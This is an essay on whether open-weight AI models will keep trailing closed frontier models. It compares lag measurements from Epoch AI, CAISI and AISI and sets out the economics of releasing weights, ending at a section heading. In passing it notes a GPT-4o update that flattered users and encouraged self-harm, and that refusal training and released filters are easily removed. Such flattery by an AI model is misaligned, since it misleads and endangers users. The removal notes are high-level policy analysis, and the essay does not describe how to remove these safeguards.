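# Will second-place AI developers keep releasing near-frontier model weights?

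## What is the claim that the open gap is permanent?

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, people with the resources and expertise can run such a model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), usually for a fee, and the weights stay on the company's servers.

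For several years, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, tending to reach the same level some months later. People who call this gap permanent think it will last because trailing developers gain by releasing their weights and leading developers gain by withholding theirs. If they are right, protecting closed models restricts access to each level of capability for only a limited number of months.

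"Open" covers several legal arrangements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models, sorts downloadable ones into three licence classes: unrestricted, restricted use and non-commercial. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, while Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 is in the restricted-use class. The class matters little for questions of misuse, because people who intend to misuse a model can ignore its licence. Releasing weights under any of these licences does not make a model "open source" in the full sense. James Landay of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), wants developers to release training data and code as well, and calls releasing weights alone "open distribution".

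### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional" for this reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but existing copies would have kept working.

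Both sides of the American policy dispute accept that developers cannot control model weights after releasing them. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Days later Anthropic, a leading closed developer, published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point as a reason for worry. Closed models, by contrast, can be withdrawn. Stanford HAI recounts that an order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline.

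### Leaders, followers and how to measure the distance

The frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. The closed frontier is the capability of the best closed model, and the open frontier is that of the best open-weight model. A leader is a developer at the frontier, and a follower is one behind it that can train models of nearly the same ability. A follower that overtakes everyone becomes a leader and, according to the argument below, would then stop publishing its best weights.

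We can measure how far open models trail closed ones as a lag or as a capability gap. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in score on a single day. If C(t) is the best closed score at time t and O(t) is the best open one, the gap is C(t) − O(t), and the lag is the L for which O(t) = C(t − L). If the closed frontier climbs at a steady rate r, the gap is r × L.

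The lag between open and closed models can stay constant in months while the gap in capability widens. Epoch AI scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. From January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models improved twice as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to about 16 points. People who depend on open models would notice a large change, but people who quote only the lag would report none.

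The length of the lag depends on which dates mark its start and end. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) records that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, so Kimi K3 was a closed model for those eleven days. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in more stages, first to vetted security partners, then through the API, and finally as weights. Leading developers do not always release their most capable models, so a lag measured from public release dates is shorter than one measured from the day a leader first had the capability.

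### Staying behind and staying close

The claim of a permanent gap combines a lower and an upper bound on L. On this view, open models stay behind because leaders withhold their weights, so L is always greater than zero. Open models also stay close because followers publish their weights, so L never exceeds some fixed limit.

A lasting gap between open and closed models need not be small, and in 2023 it was large. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, compared models from that period on a composite of four benchmarks, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. By December 2024 the gap was small. On a later version of the same comparison, the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o, a closed model from that May, scored 95.5.

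Open models could also overtake closed ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how share prices moved after two Chinese releases, does not rule out that future open models will pass the closed frontier and remain cheap. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this is possible but increasingly unlikely. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he expects it would take a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training.

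The two bounds can fail separately because they depend on different companies' decisions. The lower bound would fail if a leader published its flagship model, and the upper bound would fail if followers stopped publishing theirs. The lower bound also requires closed models to keep improving. If they stopped, followers would catch up even if no company changed its policy.

### The argument, and what would count against it

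Set out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A follower gains more by publishing its weights than by keeping them.
2. A leader gains more by keeping its weights than by publishing them.
3. At every date, some follower has the means to train a model near the frontier.
4. So the best open-weight model always trails the best closed one, by a lag that stays under some limit.
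5. So safeguards that work only on closed models protect each level of capability only for the length of that lag.

The conclusion holds as long as one second-place developer has the means to stay near the frontier and gains by publishing its weights, even if ten others stop publishing theirs.

It is far from obvious that followers gain by releasing weights, since training is expensive and the weights are given away. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the AI race using game theory. In its model, when everyone else is closed, a trailing developer does better by opening if the help and reputation it gets back outweigh the boost it gives to its strongest rival. An engineer or researcher interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) doubted that small firms gain in this way. Large companies have other services to sell, this interviewee said, but for a startup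 "the model itself is all they have". Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, asks who will keep paying for open models, because open-source software relies mainly on donated labour while training requires spending on hardware and energy. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy is part of the answer, in which case the premise that followers gain holds for as long as the policy does. That premise would be in doubt if followers kept a run of strong models to themselves while still behind, though one withheld model would be weak evidence.

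Leaders have plainer reasons for withholding their best models. According to Commey, controlled access protects subscription revenue, users' dependence on the service, the data users generate and control of the products built on top. Leaders also cite safety, which is hard to separate from commercial interest because closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes. The argument requires only that leaders withhold their best models, whatever their motive. The premise would be weakened if a leader repeatedly published its best model at launch, but not if it published a weaker one. OpenAI did the latter when it released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before the closed GPT-5. Epoch AI scores them at 140.8 and 150.0, a wider gap than the average between open and closed models in early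 2026.

The premise about means depends on resources and on spillovers, the knowledge that rivals pick up from a leader's work. Epoch AI writes in a separate analysis that knowledge spreads when researchers gossip, change employers, or rebuild a breakthrough once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Knowledge also spreads through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which Amodei says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Lambert agrees that much of the catching up probably comes from distillation, but expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

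A lag that grew with each generation would count against this premise only if followers were still publishing their best work. We can check this by comparing their downloadable models with the ones they sell as hosted services. If only the downloadable models fell further behind the leaders, followers would no longer want to publish their best work. If the hosted models fell further behind too, followers would no longer be able to keep up.

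The first conclusion is wrong if an open-weight model takes the overall lead and keeps it, or if the lag exceeds its limit. People usually don't say what that limit is, and the claim can't be tested without a number because no record of past releases can refute "some limit". Lambert's forecast of six to nine months is specific enough to be proved wrong. A limit of a year would be proved wrong if eighteen months passed without an open model matching a given closed one.

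The conclusion about safeguards assumes that whatever protects a closed model is missing from an open one or easy to remove, which the first three premises do not establish. It also assumes that anyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run Kimi K3, more than most people who could download it have. Protection can also end before open models catch up, since a well-funded adversary may steal weights or distil a hosted model. Evidence that hardware requirements or surviving safeguards kept dangerous uses rare long after open models became capable of them would count against the conclusion.

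### Which safeguards survive a download

Filters on requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, identity checks, account bans and the power to patch a model all depend on the developer's control of the service. A developer can release a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable it. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. The usual one is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Both open and closed models can have it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges it much easier to remove from open ones. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid it. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data works better, because a later user cannot reactivate what the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested that approach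 in *Deep Ignorance*. Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable defences available, though they note that a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool. A model can have both kinds of safeguard. Z.AI can guard the GLM-5.2 that it hosts, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that those protections vanish when someone runs the weights on their own hardware.

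### Two meanings of "permanent"

Some people who call the gap permanent are extending a trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed frontier about six months ahead and adds that this has "remained true for several years and seems likely to remain true". The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) argues from the history of the technology industry that open will compete with closed because it "always has". Extending the trend may be a sensible way to bet, but a few years is a short record, and the trend alone doesn't show what would end it.

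The stronger meaning is that the gap persists because no one involved gains by changing course. If so, the gap should remain when different companies take over but disappear if their incentives change, which the trend alone does not predict. There has been one rough test. Lambert notes that the leading open models were once almost always Meta's and that over the year to February 2026 they all came from China, yet the lag held at around six months. This fits the incentive explanation, but it is only one handover, between developers that differ in much besides their rank.

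Even on the stronger meaning, incentives give more support to the claim that open models will stay behind than to the claim that they will stay close. Incentives can explain why leaders withhold weights and why followers want to publish them, but they cannot guarantee that a follower will have the chips, money and know-how to stay near the frontier. Lambert himself has grown more doubtful on this point. A later Interconnects essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, calls it a mistake to treat the gap as static and predicts that the best open models will soon fall further behind. If that happens, open models would no longer be close, even if every developer kept acting exactly as the argument expects.

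## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. Tests with secret questions give longer lags, up to about ten months. The figures vary partly because open models are better at some tasks than others and partly because researchers calculate the lag differently.

### Working out one lag

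The ECI is the simplest measure to start with because Epoch AI publishes a table of models' scores and release dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 150.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The first closed model to score at least as high appears to be Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0), GPT-5 Pro (October, 150.2) and GPT-5.1 (13 November, 149.7) all score slightly lower than Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged closed models by 153 days, or about five months.

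The true lag could be longer, because several closed models released before 18 November have no ECI score, including xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Grok 4 Heavy came out in July 2025, so if it would have scored 151.6 or more, the lag is over nine months.

The lag for the same release also depends on which level of capability is measured. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the closed frontier when it was released, but it appears to be the first open model to score above GPT-5, which had been out for 256 days. GPT-5's level of capability was therefore available only from closed models for more than eight months. The eight-month figure is more useful for estimating how long a given capability stays behind the safeguards on closed models.

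The lag and the capability gap on any single date mostly depend on who released a model last, and the two jump at different times. Kimi K2.5, the best open model before Kimi K2.6, scores 148.2 and was 173 days behind when it came out in January 2026. No better open model followed for twelve weeks, so the lag grew to 255 days by 19 April. The next day, Kimi K2.6 cut the lag to 153 days and the capability gap from 9.5 points to 6.1. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which immediately widened the gap to 7.8 points, while the lag kept growing by one day per day.

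### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average over many days, which smooths out the jumps. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To judge this, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples.

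This rule is generous to open models, since one that scores lower in 19 out of 20 resamples still counts as level. Gemini 3 Pro scores less than two points above Kimi K2.6, well within the margin of error on either score, so Kimi K2.6 probably counts as level with it. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

The average capability gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) fits the six-month figure better than the four-month one. Epoch AI found that the closed frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, four months of progress is a little under 5 points and six months is 7. The headline result of "four months or 8 points" resolves uncertainty in favor of open models when estimating the lag, but not when estimating the gap.

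In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points since January 2023. The lag seems to have grown by a month, but there are two reasons not to give this increase much weight.

The first is that the lag varied a great deal over the nearly three years that the older average covers. By Epoch AI's current scores, the first open model to pass the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, appears to have been Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released 16 months later in July 2024. DeepSeek's R1 passed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, just over four months after o1-preview's release.

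The second is that Epoch AI's scores change as new benchmark results come in. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table and 140.6 in the May 2026 one, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. The older scores put Kimi K2 ten months behind the first closed model to reach its level, and the newer ones put it about seven months behind. A one-month rise in the average lag is weak evidence of a trend when new benchmark results alone can cut one model's lag by three months.

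Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low. It can score only models with enough public results, which leaves out models that leading developers haven't released. It also cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

### Why secret tests give longer lags

Questions and answers from public benchmarks end up on web pages and from there in training data. Developers can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up, which improves the score more than the general ability the test is meant to measure. A private benchmark is harder to prepare for because its owner doesn't publish the questions.

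In spring 2026, open models were four to six months behind closed models across nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind across eight private ones. These figures rest on about 110 data points, each of which is the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing a particular score threshold. Most of the benchmarks have a threshold at every five percentage points. For instance, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Because this method measures how long each level of capability stayed closed, as in the GPT-5 example above, it tends to give longer lags than Epoch AI's daily comparison, even on the same tests.

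What a lag like this means on a chart depends on which of its two dates the chart uses. A forward-looking measure assigns the 4.3 months to September 2024, as the time open models took to match the best closed model of that month. A backward-looking measure assigns them to January 2025, as the age of the capability that open models had just reached.

Most people care about the forward question, but nobody can yet answer it for recent closed models because open models have not caught up with them. Leaving out these unfinished cases would make recent lags look short, since only the quickest catch-ups would be in the data. Backward measures, including Epoch AI's averages and the 17-benchmark figures, avoid this problem, but they cannot show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. If closed developers made a sudden leap, the full length of the new lag would become clear only when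 an open model caught up.

WeirdML is a private benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, each of which requires a model to write working code, with five attempts per run. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis from about August 2025, found that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on this benchmark. They had still not matched o1, the full version of o1-preview, 11 months after the preview came out. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 fell short, and newer Chinese models had only matched DeepSeek. On the ECI, by contrast, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 in July 2025, seven months after o1's full release. The WeirdML analysis describes its conclusions as tentative. WeirdML is also one of the eight benchmarks used to estimate the longer lags measured on private benchmarks, so the analysis doesn't independently support those estimates.

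Better support comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. On CAISI's own set of nine benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI chose its set in advance, so it did not pick benchmarks because DeepSeek did badly on them.

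To combine its benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale it uses to report ability, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a typical task, GPT-5.5's odds of success were thus about 14 times as high.

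CAISI found a similar contrast between public and private tests two months later. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs to fix, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had put its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

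Preparation for the test may not be the only explanation, because bad hosting could also lengthen some of the private lags. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, to keep the questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. This doesn't apply to CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce scores the developers had published.

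A more serious possibility is that private tests are often harder. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. On CTF-Archive, CAISI's public but difficult collection of hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Public and private lags probably differ in part because easy public tests can no longer separate good models from better ones.

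The lag estimates from private benchmarks may also be somewhat too high. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models have more chances of one because testers run more of them. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which may have raised its scores there. Even so, CAISI used different tests and a different method and estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, close to the private range. The true lag in early 2026 was probably longer than Epoch AI's headline estimate of four months.

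### Cyber capability and furniture assembly

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on tasks from beginner to expert level. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

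The lag was longer when models had to carry out a whole attack. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours or so. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

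AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months in overall cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It says it did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of four months. CAISI estimated a longer lag of about six months for GLM-5.2's overall ability, which was level with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

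*Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's findings, later listed a longer lag on cyber tests. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on a version of the ECI built from such tests, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Open models trail by more than the ECI average suggests in visual and spatial reasoning, as well as in software. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested how well models understand IKEA furniture assembly from 60 photographs of three builds, and open models were about seven months behind. AI scores on this test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about 5 percentage points a month. If that progress was steady, a seven-month lag meant a difference of about 36 points, enough to separate a model that is usually right about the assembly from one that is usually wrong.

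All these lags describe the best open model, which few people can run at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, some people thought the lag had disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the evaluator Arena ranked the model above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building what users see on a website). In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

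Government tests of hacking ability gave a different result. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. They also ran ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into an attack. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the worst outcome for a victim, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for about 20 of the flaws.

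UK AISI and CAISI did not use these results to estimate a lag in months, and they tested only cyber skills. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives rough dates for a similar milestone, solving some of the long attack scenarios in its CyScenarioBench. Every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. The lag for this first success was therefore about half a year or less, though the best closed models may since have improved well beyond that level.

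Whether GLM-5.3 trails closed models again depends on the test. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put it slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%), but far behind on ExploitBench (54.4% to 78.0%). GPT-5.6 Sol also scored within a point of both models on CyberGym, which suggests that the test has become too easy to rank the best models.

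GLM-5.3's strength in coding has some outside support. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the model came second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent ranking based on hard software projects. Its predecessor was fifth. So by autumn 2026 open models were close to the frontier in several kinds of coding, but the best available figure for their lag in hacking was still six to seven months.

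### Is the lag growing?

The fairest way to look for a trend is to compare results from the same organisation, since each uses its own tests and counting method.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| General ability, CAISI | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
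| Cyber, AISI | 6–10 months (open models of January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (open models of April to June 2026) |

One of the three lags grew and two shrank. The fall in CAISI's lag is the least informative, because it comes from comparing two models released less than two months apart, and the second was simply better. The fall in AISI's lag covers a longer period and more models, but only in hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data on general ability, also found that the lag had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months.

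The 17 benchmarks suggest the opposite. On both the public and private ones, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. This pattern is hard to dismiss because it appears in two sets of tests with nothing in common. But R1 caught up unusually fast, so almost any later period would look worse by comparison. The lag has still shrunk since GPT-4, which stayed ahead of open-weight models for 16 months.

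Open models may also be about to fall further behind on cyber tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, which is consistent with the lag having grown after those jumps, but Epoch AI used a different scale and the difference is small.

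It is therefore unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but its size is less uncertain. The broad measurements from 2026 all fall between four and ten months, and Lambert's forecast of six to nine months is within that range. The evidence so far is consistent with the claim that open models stay within a year of the closed frontier. The latest of these results dates from October 2026, so closed models released since then could have lengthened the lag, and backward-looking measures would not yet show it.

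## Why would a company give away a model it paid to train?

Economists first asked this question about software. Companies such as IBM paid for work on Linux, an operating system that anyone can copy for free. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue that a company gains by publishing code it owns when this raises its profit on something else it sells by more than it could have made by selling the code.

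A company that couldn't have sold much of its code gives up little by releasing it. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected companies to be most tempted to release code when they are too small to compete or are "lagging behind the leader and about to become extinct". DeepSeek and Moonshot trail the leaders by months and have paying customers, so they give up more by releasing weights than a failing software firm does by releasing code, and they need to gain more in return.

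Giving away a model could help a developer sell products or services that people use with it, cut a rival's profits, reach users the developer lacks the computers to serve, win buyers who distrust the developer, attract staff, or learn from what other people do with the model. As the developer catches up with the leader, some of these gains shrink and others grow.

### Selling something else

A complement is a product that people want more of when another product gets cheaper. Hewlett-Packard released some of its software to help programmers adapt Linux to its processors. Lerner and Tirole compare this to giving away a razor to sell its complement, the blades. In Hewlett-Packard's case, the complement was consulting services.

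Economides and Katsamakas (2006), in *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms*, modelled how much the seller of a complement can gain. Take a platform, such as an operating system, with price p₀, and an application that runs on it, with price p₁. Sales of the application are

q₁ = a₁ − b₁p₁ − dp₀

Here a₁ is the number of copies of the application people would take if both products were free, b₁ is the number of sales lost when the application's price rises by one, and d is the number lost when the platform's price rises by one. Copies cost nothing to make. If the platform's owner charges application sellers no fee, the application's seller can earn at most (a₁ − dp₀)² / 4b₁. With a₁ = 100, b₁ = 1, d = 0.5 and a platform price p₀ of 40, this maximum is 1,600. It rises to 2,500 if the platform becomes free.

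Economides and Katsamakas found that, under some conditions, a company selling an application earns more when the underlying platform is free than it and the platform's owner would earn together if the platform were proprietary. They suggest this as a reason for IBM to promote Linux. They also found that when the two kinds of platform compete directly, the proprietary one is likely to have a larger market share and more profit. A company can therefore profit from an open product even if that product never leads the market.

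Fosfuri, Giarratana and Luzzi (2008) found a similar pattern among real companies in *The Penguin Has Entered the Building*. Firms were more likely to release open-source products if they had many hardware trademarks, and less likely if they had many software trademarks.

Leisten's *Open (?) AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI models. According to the summary in *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), a developer can either sell access to its model or give the model away and earn money from a complementary service, such as hosting or partnerships with large businesses. Giving the model away can pay if the service is profitable enough and other people's applications bring it more customers. Hosting is a weak complement because any company with enough chips can also host a published model. The developer needs some advantage over other hosts, such as knowing how to run its own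 model more cheaply.

A company can also publish part of its work and sell the rest. Joachim Henkel, who studied firms that built devices on Linux, called this "selective revealing" in a 2006 paper. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes (2009) describe "mixed source" firms that publish a basic version of their software and charge for extensions. OpenAI similarly released the weights of gpt-oss-120b but kept the stronger GPT-5 closed.

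Releasing a model's weights can help a developer sell complementary products, and this benefit need not shrink as the developer catches up with the leader, since a better free model should attract more users. But the developer also gives up more revenue by publishing, because it could have charged more for access to a better model.

### When does withholding start to pay?

Suppose a follower earns money from access to its model and from a complement, such as support for businesses that use the model. If it publishes the weights, it keeps only a fifth of its access fees because other companies can host the model, but it sells more of the complement. The figures below are invented and show profit in millions of dollars a year. They leave out the cost of training, which the company has already paid.

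| | Far behind the leader | Close behind | Level with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access fees if withheld | 20 | 60 | 300 |
| Complement if withheld | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| **Total if withheld** | **50** | **100** | **360** |
| Access fees if published | 4 | 12 | 60 |
| Complement if published | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| **Total if published** | **84** | **112** | **210** |

When the company is far behind the leader, releasing the weights means giving up $16 million in fees to earn an extra $50 million from the complement. When it is close behind, it gives up $48 million to earn an extra $60 million. Once it catches up, a release would lose it $240 million in fees and earn it only an extra $90 million, so it does better by withholding the weights.

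The company would start withholding its weights before it caught up with the leader. If the gain on the complement stayed at $60 million, withholding would be more profitable once access fees passed $75 million, a quarter of what the company could charge at the frontier. The argument for a permanent gap depends on followers continuing to publish when they are a few months behind. If the access fees they could charge rise quickly as they close that gap, they may stop publishing while still in second place.

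Little evidence shows where the switch comes for real developers. Jamison and Yu included a similar effect in their analysis of 95 open-weight models from five developers, as a disadvantage of openness that grows as a model's quality approaches the best available. When they fitted their equations to data from July 2023 to October 2025, this term contributed little, and under one alternative assumption it fell to zero. Their data include only published models, so the analysis compares degrees of openness and does not cover the choice between publishing a model and withholding it.

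### Nvidia's chips sell whoever leads

The company would keep publishing even when level with the leader if it had a large enough complement. Suppose it also earned $5 billion a year from a second complement, and publishing raised those earnings by a tenth. The extra $500 million would outweigh the $240 million in lost fees.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run AI, is the closest real example. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Lerner and Tirole made the same argument about Intel, whose profits they expected to rise if Linux, which is free, replaced Windows on personal computers.

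Nvidia also publishes its own Nemotron models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a US ban on Chinese open models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the signatories of Nvidia's July letter in favour of open weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

Lerner and Tirole expected companies to spend only limited amounts on open projects, because everyone who sells a complement benefits whether or not they helped pay. This is less of a problem for Nvidia, whose share of the chip market is so large that it keeps much of the benefit.

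Nvidia gains when open models lead people to buy more computing, even if those models stay behind closed ones. Closed developers also buy its chips, and a free model as good as theirs would reduce the revenue they use to pay for those chips. Nvidia may do best if open models are good enough to attract new users but not good enough to ruin some of its largest customers. Even so, it would have the same reason to release models if it caught up with the leading developers, and it has far more money to spend on training than most followers.

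### Lowering what a rival can charge

Publishing a good model also limits the price of better ones. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) shows how this works for Windows and Linux. A buyer who can get Linux for free will pay at most the difference in value between the two for Windows. If a closed AI model is worth $100 a month to its keenest user and a free one is worth $70, the closed developer can charge that user at most $30. If the free model improves until it is worth $90, the limit falls to $10.

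Releasing the weights therefore undercuts the leader more as the follower catches up. If the follower takes the lead, releasing them would undercut its own best product instead.

A free competitor doesn't necessarily displace the market leader. In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, Windows and Linux both get better as more people use them, and Linux improves more with each added user. If Microsoft priced Windows to maximize its current profit, Linux would eventually replace it. But if Microsoft keeps the price low enough to hold on to users, Windows stays ahead indefinitely, however fast Linux improves, though Microsoft earns less than it would as a monopolist.

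That result holds only if the advantage from past sales lasts long enough. Microsoft is also more likely to have to leave the market if it pays a fixed development cost in every period, as AI developers do. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat cite earlier work by Bitzer (2000) in which the proprietary developer may give up altogether. The more similar the free and paid products are, the more likely prices are to fall too low to cover the developer's costs. Open models could then catch up because closed development had slowed.

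It is less clear why a follower would spend money to reduce the leader's revenue. Users keep most of the money the leader loses, and other followers benefit without releasing anything. The motive makes more sense for a company that competes with the leader in another market, or for one like Meta, which said in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business.

### More demand than Moonshot could serve

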